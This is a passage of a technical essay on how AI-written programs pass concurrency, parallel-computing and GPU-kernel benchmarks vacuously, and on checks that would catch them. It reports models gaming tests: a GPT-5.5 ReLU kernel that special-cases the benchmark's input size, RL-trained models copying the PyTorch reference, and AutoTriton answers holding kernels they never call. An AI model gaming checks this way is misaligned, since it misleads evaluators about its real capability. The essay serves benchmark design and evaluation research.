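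Two cases out of 115 would correspond to about 14 of the 829 passes. If that is right, and the true number of single-threaded programs is 23, the thread counter detected about three in five of the programs whose threads did not interact. This estimate is very rough because, with only two cases, the number among the 829 could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 50. Huang and colleagues also chose the sample to cover all models and problems. If they mean all 115 problems, the sample has exactly one program for each, so a problem that few models solved counts as much as one that nearly all of them solved.

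The audit covered only first attempts. Given three attempts at each task, GPT-4o passed 95 tasks instead of 69 and moved ahead of both Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but nobody inspected the extra passes.

### Checking for interaction

Requiring programs to create more threads would not help much. A model can put all the work into one extra thread while the main thread waits, and the counter will record two. It can also start one worker thread, wait for it to finish, and then start another. That program has three threads including the main one, but the two workers never run at the same time.

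A better check would look for a witness, an execution in which threads share data and handle it correctly. York University's definition covers most of this. Two different threads should access the same location and at least one should write to it, but here the accesses must be synchronised. JPF's race detector already monitors how threads access shared variables, so a listener could report whether such an execution occurred.

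It would have to check the right object, though. In the server program, both workers return to the pool's queue for more work, so they do share some data inside Java's standard library. York University notes that the race detector ignores the standard library by default. That setting would keep the queue from counting as interaction, but it would also hide what happens inside a `ConcurrentHashMap`, where the threads of a good vehicle tracker would interact. The designers would therefore need to specify for each task which object the threads should share.

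Threads should also overlap in time. *Synchronization Coverage* (Dern, 2009) describes how testers at Microsoft found this problem in human-written tests. Its example is a queue that uses a lock so that several threads can add and remove items. A test that adds the number 10 and then removes it executes every statement in the queue's code, so it gets 100% on the usual measure of test coverage, even though it uses only one thread, which never has to wait for the lock. Dern and a colleague built a tool that recorded, for each lock, whether a thread had ever tried to take it while it was already held.

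The tool showed that some of Microsoft's multi-threaded tests were not really concurrent. In one example, two threads each added ten items to the queue. The jobs were so short that one thread usually finished before the other began. Giving each thread more items made an overlap more likely. CONCUR does not rely on chance, because JPF systematically tries different orders. If JPF explored every order and no thread ever had to wait for a lock, the program could not produce an overlap at that lock.

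Dern took the idea from IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, where Beer and colleagues had worked on vacuous formulas some years earlier. In *Applications of Synchronization Coverage*, Bron, Farchi and colleagues (2005) proposed that tests should show, for each locked section of code, a thread inside it making another thread wait and a thread waiting to enter it. In their experience, most projects did very badly on this measure unless testers deliberately provoked conflicts between threads, because programmers keep locked sections short and threads seldom conflict there by chance.

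Bron and colleagues also suggest removing all the locks from a program and running its tests again. If the tests still pass, they never tested the locks. This would work well in CONCUR. When two customers share an account with a lock, removing the lock creates a data race, and JPF reports it. When each customer has a separate account, or one thread makes both deposits, removing the lock changes nothing and the program passes again, which would be a reason to reject its first pass.

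This method also has gaps. A program that relies on `ConcurrentHashMap` has no locks of its own to remove. The benchmark would have to replace the map with an ordinary one and also change the race detector's settings, or the detector would ignore the resulting race. A correct program may also contain an unnecessary lock, and it would behave the same without it. As Dern points out, a measure based on existing locks can't detect a missing one. JPF's race detector should find many of those cases, though.

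None of this would catch the four programs that passed incorrect values between threads. JPF can catch those only if the program contains assertions such as York University's "the balance is 2". Huang and colleagues suggest that future versions could insert assertions automatically. An assertion alone is not enough, because one thread that makes both deposits also ends with a balance of 2. The benchmark would need the assertion to check that the result is right and a witness to show that threads produced it together.

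Assertions are difficult to insert when each model chooses its own names and structure. The designers could avoid this by specifying the class and its methods in the prompt and supplying the main method themselves. Their code would create one vehicle tracker, start two threads that move the same vehicle, and check its location afterwards. This would also properly test the 19 single-threaded programs, since the supplied code would start the threads. However, models would not have to show that they can start and coordinate threads, which is part of what CONCUR is meant to measure, so some tasks would still have to ask for a whole program.

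Another option is to make the interaction between threads the task. DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench* (2026), a benchmark still in development, will test whether AI agents can find, trigger and repair about 200 real concurrency bugs. To trigger a bug that depends on timing, an agent has to produce an execution in which the threads interfere with each other.

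## Parallel programs that do all the work serially

CONCUR's tasks call for threads because threads can interfere with each other, but in scientific computing, programmers use parallelism mainly to get results sooner. A program that does everything on one processor core is slower, but it still passes a check that compares numbers, like the serial loop in the parallel sum. The standard frameworks in this field are OpenMP and MPI (Message Passing Interface). OpenMP lets a programmer mark a loop in ordinary C, C++ or Fortran code so that threads on one machine share its iterations. An MPI program runs as several processes, often on different machines, that exchange data in messages.

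### Searching the program's text

*Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (Nichols, Davis and colleagues, 2024) introduced ParEval, an early benchmark of parallel programming. It has 60 problems, such as sorting an array or computing a sum. Each has a serial version and versions for six parallel settings, including OpenMP, MPI and GPUs, for a total of 420 tasks. ParEval runs each program and compares its output with that of a handwritten serial baseline. A program with the right output still fails if it does not use the framework named in the prompt. Nichols and colleagues give the example of a serial program written for an OpenMP prompt. They detect such programs by searching the program's text with "several string matching criteria".

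GPT-4 passed 76% of the serial tasks and 38% of the parallel ones. The University of Maryland's *ParEval Leaderboard* (2024) gives one parallel score per model, so readers cannot tell how much of that gap comes from wrong programs and how much from correct programs that ran serially.

In the slides for a talk about the benchmark, Nichols and colleagues show two answers to an OpenMP task that asks for the sum of the element-by-element products of two lists. One is a plain loop, and the other is the same loop with the line `#pragma omp parallel for` above it. The plain loop is always right but serial. In the marked loop, all the threads add to the same variable without synchronisation, so additions can get lost. OpenMP's `reduction` clause prevents this by giving each thread its own subtotal. Comparing outputs alone would favour the plain loop, but the text search rejects it. The output comparison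 should reject the marked loop, as long as an addition gets lost during the test.

A program that never mentions a framework almost certainly doesn't use it, but one that does mention it may still do all its work serially. Another task in the slides is to write an MPI program that checks whether a number occurs in exactly one of two lists. Every process has a complete copy of both lists, and only process 0 has to return the answer. A program could ask MPI for its process number, let process 0 search both lists and leave the other processes idle. It would contain a real MPI call and give the right answer. Similarly, an OpenMP program can mark a loop as parallel and, on the same line, limit it to one thread. Stricter search patterns would catch some of these cases, but often you can only tell how a program divides its work by running it.

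### MPI programs that barely communicate

In *LLM Benchmarking with LLaMA2*, Diehl, Moraru and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, for programs that simulate heat spreading along a rod. Such a program tracks the temperature at a row of points and repeatedly updates each point using its own temperature and its neighbours'. In a parallel version, each process normally handles one stretch of the rod, and neighbouring processes exchange the temperatures at their shared boundary after every step.

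The model's C++ program started and closed MPI, but otherwise it called the library only to define a data type that it never used. No process sent a message, so the program was effectively serial. It would also have failed an output check, but only because mistakes in the serial code made its results wrong.

The Fortran program gave the correct result after Diehl and colleagues fixed its input parameters. They found only one call to an MPI routine in the code. Process 0 set up the whole rod and broadcast it to the other processes, and then every process computed the entire rod, so running the program on eight processes runs the same simulation eight times.

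Only the Python program tried to divide the rod among processes and exchange temperatures between them as it ran. It gave a wrong result with two processes and deadlocked with more than three. A check of the final temperatures would therefore pass the corrected Fortran program, which does not divide the work among its processes, and fail the Python program.

MPI lets processes communicate, but the programmer has to divide the work among them. The Fortran program contains the right library calls, starts as many processes as the user asks for and keeps them all busy. Counting processes or measuring how busy each core is would therefore not show whether the program divides the work.

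Counting messages would work for this task. Diehl and colleagues' test has 100 points and 1,000 time steps, and a change at one point spreads to its neighbours with each step, so the final temperature at any point depends on the whole rod. A process that receives nothing after the start can get the right answer only if it computes the whole rod itself. Other tasks need hardly any messages. Each pixel in a picture of the Mandelbrot fractal is independent of the others, so processes have to communicate only to assemble the finished image.

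In *LLM-HPC++*, Diehl, Nader and Gupta (2025) gave that task to newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude. At first, the generated code computed the same picture several times. After the researchers specified in the prompt that the number of partitions should be configurable, the programs divided the picture and ran faster on more machines, although LLaMA's needed repairs first. The redundant work may therefore have been due more to an unclear prompt than to the models' limitations.

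### Serial loops among 64 workers

Later benchmarks treat serial programs in different ways. *ParEval-Repo* (Davis, Khillan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can translate whole programs from one framework to another. If the prompt asks for a program that runs on a GPU, the translation must actually run there and not fall back to the main processor. *CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests parallel code for three kinds of processor. It scores speed separately from correctness, which it checks by comparing outputs with the expected numbers, within a tolerance. A serial routine that produces the right numbers would pass this check.

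Bantel, Roth and colleagues (November 2026) gave such programs their own label, "correct, no parallelism", in *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* They asked five open models to solve seven numerical problems with OpenMP and three more specialised frameworks, HPX, StarPU and TTG. In all four, the programmer breaks the work into tasks, and the framework assigns them to worker threads. The models worked as agents that could compile and test their code. A program had to match the reference output on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 threads.

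Each model wrote 28 parallel programs and 7 serial ones. Bantel and colleagues' totals imply these results for the three strongest models' parallel programs:

| Model | Correct output | No parallelism | Correct and parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.8:27b | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| ornith:35b | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| qwen3.6:35b | 23 | 7 | 16 |

qwen3.6:35b ties for first place by output alone, but it is clearly third without its seven vacuous passes, which are 30% of the total. Some of the seven were plain serial loops. In two others, the model used StarPU but submitted the entire serial algorithm as a single task, which left the other workers idle.

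Bantel and colleagues found that models resorted to serial code most often with TTG, the newest and least documented framework. The serial programs they describe are all matrix factorisations, which were among the hardest problems in the study. If this pattern holds generally, vacuous passes raise scores most on the tasks that should best separate strong models from weak ones.

Counting threads, as CONCUR does, would not have caught these programs. The benchmark supplies the main function, starts the framework and creates the worker threads, so even a serial loop runs in a program with up to 64 of them.

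### Speedup and efficiency

Since the purpose of these programs is speed, designers can test for parallelism by timing them. The speedup on n workers (threads or processes) is

speedup = serial time / time on n workers,

and the efficiency is

efficiency = speedup / n.

If a task takes 80 seconds serially and 10 seconds on eight workers, the speedup is 8 and the efficiency is 1. A serial program still takes 80 seconds with eight workers available, so its speedup is 1 and its efficiency is 0.125. The Fortran heat program would do no better, because each of its processes computes the whole rod. Unlike a text search or a thread count, measuring speedup exposes both idle workers and workers that repeat each other's work.

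Efficiency is hard to interpret without the number of workers. A serial program's efficiency is about 0.13 on eight workers, but about 0.03 on the 32 threads that Nichols and colleagues used for OpenMP in ParEval, and about 0.002 on the 512 processes they used for MPI. GPT-4's parallel programs in ParEval had an average speedup of 20.28 and an average efficiency of 0.13. That efficiency is poor, but it is not a sign that the programs were serial.

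ParEval measures speedup against the time of its handwritten serial baseline, so a program without any parallelism has a speedup above 1 if it is faster than the baseline. Nichols and colleagues left search problems out of their speedup results because some speedups were larger than the number of workers. They do not explain these large speedups, but one likely reason is that a search can stop at the first match. A thread that happens to start near the match finishes almost at once, and so would a serial program that started there.

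Designers can avoid this by dividing the program's own time on one worker by its time on eight, but that fails for programs that ignore the requested number of workers. In the Mandelbrot study, Diehl and colleagues found several programs that always used all 20 cores. One of ChatGPT 4's programs set the number of threads through an OpenMP setting, but the compiler used a different library, which ignored it. These programs took the same time however many threads the researchers requested, as a serial program would. Limiting such a program to one core through the operating system would give a proper single-worker time.

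Combining speed and correctness in one score can hide the problem again. Bantel, Strack and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Performance*, proposed a score that is half correctness and half scaling. In the November study, the scaling half is the average efficiency on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 threads. A serial program's efficiencies are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/64, which average 0.28. With full marks for correctness, it would score

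½ × 1 + ½ × 0.28 = 0.64.

The best model in that study scored 0.67 and ornith:35b scored 0.64. Bantel and colleagues counted programs without parallelism as incorrect. Without that rule, a model could have equalled ornith:35b by submitting a correct serial program for every task.

### Parallel programs that do not get faster

A program that does its work in parallel can still have a low speedup, because starting threads and combining their results takes time. On a small input, this overhead can cancel the gain. Suppose that adding up a million numbers takes 1 millisecond on one thread, and that starting and coordinating four threads takes 0.8 milliseconds. The parallel version then takes 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05 milliseconds, a speedup of 0.95. With 100 million numbers, the same program takes 100 milliseconds on one thread and 25.8 on four, a speedup of 3.9.

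In *Generated, Parallel, Scalable?* (Bantel, Roth and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote and timed parallel programs in the language Julia. One of the three models, Qwen3-Coder-Next, often chose problems so small that overhead dominated its measurements, although the prompt had told it to choose larger ones. The study also shows why testing on only two threads is risky, since one of the frameworks, Dagger.jl, reserves a thread for scheduling and leaves only one worker.

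Large inputs do not always help, because the cores also share the machine's memory. One problem in the November study is to multiply a long list of numbers by a constant and add the result to another list. Each number needs so little arithmetic that the cores spend most of their time waiting for data, and the median speedup was only 1.4 on a machine with 64 cores. Even OpenBLAS, a widely used numerical library, had a speedup of only 2.5 on one of the factorisations when it used both of the machine's processors, so a benchmark that required an efficiency of, say, 0.5 would have rejected it.

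By contrast, when the task was to approximate π by summing many independent terms, 7 of the 11 correct programs had speedups between 48 and 61 on 64 cores, so a serial program would stand out. Timing is good evidence of parallelism on large problems with a lot of arithmetic, especially if the designers have measured the speedup of a good parallel solution on the same machine.

Efficiency is less suitable for ranking programs because slow code often scales better. The π programs by qwen3.6:35b took ten times as long per step as the other models' programs, but they scaled almost perfectly because the overhead was small by comparison. Bantel and colleagues therefore report running times as well.

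Some programs fall between serial and parallel. In the February study, Qwen-Coder often wrote π programs in which up to 128 threads drew random numbers from one shared generator. The threads divided the work but competed for the generator, so the programs scaled badly. In the November study, qwen3.6:35b's StarPU program for the list problem split the work into several tasks but declared that each task writes to the whole output list, so StarPU ran them one after another to keep the writes in order. Bantel and colleagues counted this program as parallel, but if the intended property is that several workers share the work at the same time, its pass was vacuous too.

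A log of when each task started and finished could have settled that case. Two tasks that overlapped in time, each computing a different part of a correct result, would show that the program did some of its work in parallel. Timing alone could not have settled it, because even a good parallel program gains little speed on the list problem.

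## GPU kernels whose correct answer is too easy to match

Benchmarks of GPU kernels also usually compare a program's numbers with a reference, and on some tasks almost any output is close enough to pass, even from a kernel that skipped the work. The best-studied case is *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which collected 250 pieces of code written with PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, and asked models to replace each one with something faster. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 whole neural networks.

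For each task, the model sees the PyTorch code and the function that generates its inputs. It writes a new version, usually with a custom GPU kernel. The benchmark runs both versions on five random inputs of a fixed size, compares the outputs and times the two programs. The speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the new version's time. The main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new version is correct and has a speedup above p.

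To justify using only five inputs, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on a set of five inputs and a set of 100. In both sets, 50 kernels passed on every input and 19 gave wrong values on every input. The other 31 crashed, did not compile or returned an output of the wrong shape. This suggests that five inputs work as well as 100 of the same kind. The results would also look like this if the inputs were so alike that a kernel that passes vacuously on one passes on all.

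### Softmax and a tensor of zeros

KernelBench allows each element an error of up to atol + rtol × |reference|. If a kernel returns a tensor (an array of numbers) that contains only zeros, the error is |reference| itself, and the rule becomes

|reference| ≤ atol / (1 − rtol).

With both tolerances at 0.01, zero is an acceptable answer wherever the correct value is below about 0.0101.

According to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026), KernelBench sets both the absolute tolerance (atol) and the relative tolerance (rtol) to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers (fp32) and to 0.01 for 16-bit formats such as bf16. The 16-bit formats need looser tolerances because a single rounding in bf16 can change a number by up to 0.4%. PyTorch's defaults for the same comparison are an atol of 0.00000001 and an rtol of 0.00001, which would reject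 most correct bf16 kernels.

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. KernelBench's softmax task has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers, so the entries in each row of the correct answer average 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The bf16 tolerance is about four thousand times larger, so a tensor of zeros passes.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the first 60 tasks of Level 1 and found four on which zeros pass at bf16:

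| Task | Largest value in the correct answer | Zeros pass at fp32 | Zeros pass at bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0000040 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.000040 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

Agarwal and colleagues noticed the problem in two softmax kernels from their own results. KernelBench had scored one of them at 283 times the speed of PyTorch, but the kernel had written only 0.3% of its output, and its rows added up to 0.0026 instead of 1. The researchers investigated it only because no kernel could move that much data so quickly.

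The other kernel had a believable speedup of 1.741, and they treated it as their best result for two days. It applied softmax separately to each block of 1,024 numbers. Each row contains 384 blocks, and each block summed to 1, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. The entries were about 0.001 instead of 0.0000025, which is 384 times too large, but the error was still well within the tolerance of 0.01. The kernel would have failed under the fp32 tolerance of 0.0001, though a kernel that returned all zeros would still have passed.

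At bf16, the softmax task requires little more than every entry being smaller than about 0.01, so even a correct kernel passes vacuously. Agarwal and colleagues excluded the four tasks and calculated all their pass rates over the remaining 56. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of those 56.

### Tasks with a constant answer

In other tasks, the answer does not depend on the input. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example mean(softmax(x)). The entries of a softmax row always add to 1, so the mean of a row with n entries is 1/n. A program can return that number without reading x.

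*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and Stanford, identifies three Level 2 tasks whose answer is always zero. One of them ends by replacing every positive number with 0 and then limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1, which raises any negative numbers to 0. GPT-5.5's programs for the three tasks return zeros without doing the computation, with speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x.

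These programs are correct for every possible input, so neither a tighter tolerance nor different inputs would expose them. Spotting the simplification takes some skill, but a different skill from writing a fast kernel. Zhang and colleagues removed the three tasks. To find them, they ran the PyTorch code of all 250 tasks with three random seeds on each of four kinds of input and looked for outputs that never changed. When they used only the standard inputs, the search also flagged many sound tasks, mostly deep networks whose outputs were tiny.

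### ReLU on positive inputs

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. In the version of the task that Zhang and colleagues print, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so none is negative and the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns its input unchanged, and the benchmark scored it at 374 times the speed of PyTorch.

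ReLU replaces a number with 0 if it is negative. When a test has no negative inputs, that condition is never met, which is close to the antecedent failure that Beatty and Bryant described in hardware. METR mentions the opposite case, relu(x − 2). If x is between 0 and 1, x − 2 is always negative, so the answer is always 0 and a program can return 0 without computing anything.

### Filtering and repairing the tasks

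METR removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, barely changed from one random seed to another, or were nearly uniform along some dimension. It repaired some others by changing the networks' weights or the spread of the inputs. METR counted 45 of the 250 tasks (18%) as removed by the filters, while Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a post by the benchmark's designers, gives the number as 43. METR warned that some of the remaining tasks were probably flawed as well.

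The number of tasks counted as bad depends on the filters' thresholds. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, adapted METR's criteria, for example by removing tasks whose outputs had a standard deviation below 0.01. *KernelFoundry* (2026) reports that three of their five criteria would remove 27 tasks and leave 223. It also notes that the filters can remove sound tasks, since an output with only two entries along one dimension may naturally vary little there.

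KernelBench v0.1 replaced tasks only when they could not be repaired. It kept some of the operations that METR had flagged, because real programs use them. It changed calculations that shrank the output to almost nothing, and reordered sequences of operations that cancelled out, such as an average followed by a softmax, which produced only 1s. It also added an optional function that draws inputs from several distributions, including ones with negative numbers.

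Another change enlarged many tasks, because some had run so briefly that the fixed time needed to launch a kernel dominated the measurement. PyTorch's time for ReLU on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The ReLU task in Zhang and colleagues' study has 1.6 billion inputs, far too many to process in 0.013 milliseconds, so they evidently used the enlarged version. The softmax task in Agarwal and colleagues' study has the same dimensions. Lengthening a softmax row makes its entries smaller, so this fix made it easier for an output of zeros to pass.

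All four tasks on which an output of all zeros passes would fail METR's first filter, because their correct outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01. Removing them would leave the benchmark without softmax, one of the most common operations in language models, so it makes more sense to keep the task and change the comparison.

The v0.1 post also recommends comparing each kernel's time with the physical limits of the GPU. The enlarged ReLU task must read and write about 12.9 billion bytes, and an H100 can move at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the work takes at least 3.8 milliseconds. A kernel that does all of it can be at most about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. This test would flag the speedups of 374 and 283, but not the blockwise softmax, whose speedup of 1.741 was plausible.

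### Wrong kernels and vacuous passes

Some larger figures for KernelBench's errors mostly concern problems other than easily matched answers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. To measure this, they had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in three generated kernels for each Level 1 task and write a test for each flaw. They verified the tests by hand and ran them on a collection of kernels from the company Sakana AI.

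The checklist has a separate item for inputs that don't affect the output, where Zhu and colleagues mention mean(softmax(x)) and relu(x − 2). They attribute the 31 points to two other items, edge cases and untested variations such as different memory layouts. Their printed example is a kernel that reads uninitialised memory if it has more threads than numbers to process. That kernel is wrong and a weak test missed it, so 31 points is not an estimate of how often kernels pass vacuously.

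The same caution applies to *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026), which examined 2,638 kernels that another system had accepted and found 1,487 that pass the standard comparison but fail its stricter verifier. The most common fault was returning an ordinary number where the correct answer is infinite or undefined. KernelBench's random inputs do not normally produce such values.

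### Four versions of each input

Zhang and colleagues wanted to catch programs like the ReLU shortcut without changing the benchmark's tasks. They require each kernel to pass on the original inputs and on three altered versions, with every number multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. They keep the input size fixed because a fast kernel often depends on knowing it in advance, and they measure speed only on the original inputs.

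With negated inputs, ReLU should return only zeros, so the program that returns its input fails. Negation caught the most failures overall. The other two versions mainly expose numerical mistakes. In one Level 2 task, GPT-5.5 calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which was accurate enough on the original inputs but gave errors of up to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large. This is an ordinary bug, so not every failure on the new inputs reveals a vacuous pass.

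Zhang and colleagues had seven models attempt every task five times and kept each model's fastest correct attempt. On 35 tasks, at least one model's kernel passed on the original inputs but failed on another version. Of these tasks, 26 were at Level 1, where operations are simple enough for a shortcut to replace the whole calculation. GPT-5.5's average speedup at Level 1 fell from 1.37 to 1.17.

The average is a geometric mean, so with 100 tasks, a 374-fold speedup on one of them multiplies it by the 100th root of 374, or 1.06. Removing the ReLU shortcut alone would therefore lower the average from 1.37 to about 1.29, roughly two-fifths of the drop.

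Zhang and colleagues also report a larger fall, unrelated to vacuity, from switching on TF32, a mode in which PyTorch multiplies matrices on specialised parts of the GPU at slightly lower precision. This speeds up the PyTorch programs and so reduces every speedup measured against them, without making any correct kernel incorrect. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average at Level 1 is 0.90. At Level 2, the faster baseline alone lowers it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the additional inputs lower it only to 0.85. The study's headline result, a fall from 1.43 to 0.88 over all levels, is therefore mostly due to the faster baseline.

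The altered inputs do not solve the problem of tiny outputs. Tripling the inputs of the softmax task raises the largest output values to only about 0.000008. Zhang and colleagues allow an error of 0.001 at fp32, so a tensor of zeros should pass on all four versions.

The researchers looked for other surviving shortcuts by having two AI models read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged six kernels, and the researchers judged four of these to be real shortcuts. One was a program by Kimi K2.6 for the hinge loss, which measures how far a table of predictions is from a list of targets. The program matched the targets to the table's rows instead of its columns, but it only has to return the average over about a billion random entries, which is almost the same either way. METR had already noticed that averages and loss functions depend less on the particular random inputs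 as the inputs grow.

Another flagged program, by GPT-5.5, computes running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. The numbers are between 0 and 1, so within about 150 steps the product becomes too small to represent, and the rest of the row is zero. The program stops only when the product is exactly zero and leaves zeros in the remaining places. This is correct for all finite inputs, because multiplying zero by any finite number gives zero. Zhang and colleagues still count it as a hack, and one of the AI judges objected that it would fail on inputs whose product does not reach zero, but in that case the program would not stop early. The weakness is in the task, because over 99% of the correct answer is zero.

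### Errors relative to the answer

Agarwal and colleagues propose checks that do not depend on how large the correct numbers are. Their main one is the relative error over the whole output,

‖output − reference‖ / ‖reference‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries. It must be below 0.02. If the output is all zeros, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the relative error is 1, whether the correct entries are around 1,000 or around 0.0000025. In addition, the largest single error must be below 5% of the largest correct entry.

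A second check compares the share of the output that the kernel has written with the share of non-zero entries in the reference. This comparison matters because some correct kernels leave part of the output untouched. For example, one of GPT-5.6's fastest kernels multiplies triangular matrices and writes only half of the result, since the other half is zero.

The third check uses invariants, which are properties every correct output must have. For example, each row of a softmax must add up to 1, and a normalised vector must have length 1.

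Applied to some of the kernels discussed here, and to one invented softmax kernel that puts 1/393,216 in every place, the checks give these results:

| Kernel | Relative error | Share written | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, all zeros | Fails (1) | Fails | Fails (rows add up to 0) |
| Softmax, 0.3% written | Fails (about 1) | Fails | Fails (0.0026) |
| Softmax in blocks of 1,024 | Fails (about 383) | Passes | Fails (384) |
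| Softmax, 1/393,216 everywhere | Fails (about 0.28) | Passes | Passes |
| ReLU that returns its positive input | Passes (0) | Passes | Passes (nothing is negative) |

Agarwal and colleagues write that any one of the three checks detects both of their faulty kernels. That seems wrong for the check on the share of output written, because the blockwise kernel writes its whole output. They also say that a kernel cannot satisfy the invariants by accident, but the invented kernel satisfies the softmax invariant without reading its input. Relative error is the strongest of the three checks, but it catches the ReLU shortcut only with Zhang and colleagues' negated inputs. It is also undefined for the tasks whose answer is always zero, because it would divide by zero.

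Lowering the fixed tolerance may make correct kernels fail. When Zhang and colleagues tightened theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of Level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They argue that many of the rejected kernels were correct and had only added numbers in a different order from PyTorch, which changes the rounding. GPT-5.5's average speedup also rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because the stricter rule mostly excluded tasks on which its kernels were slow.

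*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) shows why no single tolerance works. For one widely used normalisation operation, correct kernels needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary inputs and 0.125 on inputs with almost no variation. A tolerance wide enough for the second group is 20 times too loose for the first. Human developers also have trouble setting tolerances, and one test in Liger-Kernel, a library of kernels for training language models, has an absolute tolerance (atol) of 10,000. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) puts typical tolerances at 10 to 1,000 times the kernels' actual error.

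Shi instead calculates how much error rounding could have caused in each element of the output for that particular input. This method caught 116 of 124 faults that Shi had planted in kernels, while four fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83. It should also reject zeros in the softmax task, because rounding explains an error of perhaps 1% of an entry, and returning zero is an error of 100%. But someone has to describe where each operation rounds.

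A benchmark designer can find tasks with tiny outputs much more easily by submitting zeros, or by comparing the largest correct value with the tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues did this for their own benchmark of 12 kernels for recommendation systems. Although they already knew about the problem in KernelBench, their first draft included a task whose largest output was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance of 0.01. After they changed the initial values, the largest output in every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

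### Accidents and deliberate shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues call GPT-5.5's ReLU program deliberate reward hacking. The program returns the input unchanged if it has exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, as it does in the benchmark, and runs a proper ReLU kernel for any other size. Including the proper kernel would make no sense if the model had simply overlooked negative numbers.

The code is strong evidence that GPT-5.5 built the shortcut around the test, but weaker evidence that it intended to cheat. The prompt includes the function that generates the inputs, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as specifying "the exact input tensors that the kernel needs to handle". If the model took that literally, returning a positive input unchanged is a valid optimisation. However, the program checks the input's size but not its sign, so it would silently give wrong answers for negative numbers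 in a table of the same size.

The two softmax kernels look more like accidents. GPU kernels commonly process data in blocks, and the blockwise softmax has the kind of fault that results from forgetting to combine the blocks' results. Agarwal and colleagues also say that both kernels arose "with no optimisation pressure", from ordinary sampling with some randomness and no training on the benchmark's score. That applies only to this experiment, though, since the models' developers may have trained them on similar tasks before.

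Zhang and colleagues also removed the test inputs from the prompt for the four tasks with surviving shortcuts. The new kernels did not contain the shortcuts, so the researchers concluded that the models had been exploiting information about the inputs. This explanation is plausible for the running product, where stopping early helps only if the product soon reaches zero. It is less convincing for the hinge loss, because confusing rows with columns is a common mistake that a second attempt might have avoided anyway.

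Accidental shortcuts can still dominate a benchmark's results, because people usually keep the fastest of many attempts. METR gave most of its models 300 attempts per task. If one attempt in 100 produced a kernel like the one with a 283x speedup, there would be a 95% chance of getting at least one in 300 attempts, and it would almost certainly be the fastest. Agarwal and colleagues point out that KernelBench's scores are also tempting to use as a reward for reinforcement learning, which would train a model to repeat whatever scored well.

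## GPU kernels that leave the work to other code

An answer to a kernel task can also pass with exactly the right numbers because other code computed them. KernelBench compares outputs, which look the same whether a new kernel or PyTorch produced them. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists three common forms of this: the answer can call an existing library, contain a kernel that the program never calls, or do nothing while the benchmark reads the reference's result from memory.

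### Library calls and uncalled kernels

PyTorch uses tuned kernels for its heavy arithmetic, many of them from Nvidia's libraries cuBLAS (for matrices) and cuDNN (for neural networks). A model that has to write its own matrix multiplication can call PyTorch's instead, which gives the right output and a speedup of about 1.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. A correct kernel earned a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one earned nothing. A copy of the PyTorch reference, with a speedup of about 1, therefore earned about 1.3. Copies were common in early experiments with small models, such as one with 7 billion parameters. Baronio and colleagues think that when a model cannot write correct kernels, copies are likely to be the only answers that earn a reward,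 so training reinforces them. Some answers copied the reference directly, while others inherited its code or fell back on PyTorch when their own kernel failed.

An answer that leaves the work to other code looks more like a solution if it includes a kernel, even one it never calls. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined AutoTriton, an earlier model that writes kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPUs. AutoTriton's developers had given no reward to answers without "@triton.jit", the marker that precedes every Triton kernel. The trained model still produced answers that contained a marked kernel but never called it. *Dr. Kernel* classed about 10% of the model's answers on Level 1 of KernelBench as reward hacking.

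### Results left in memory

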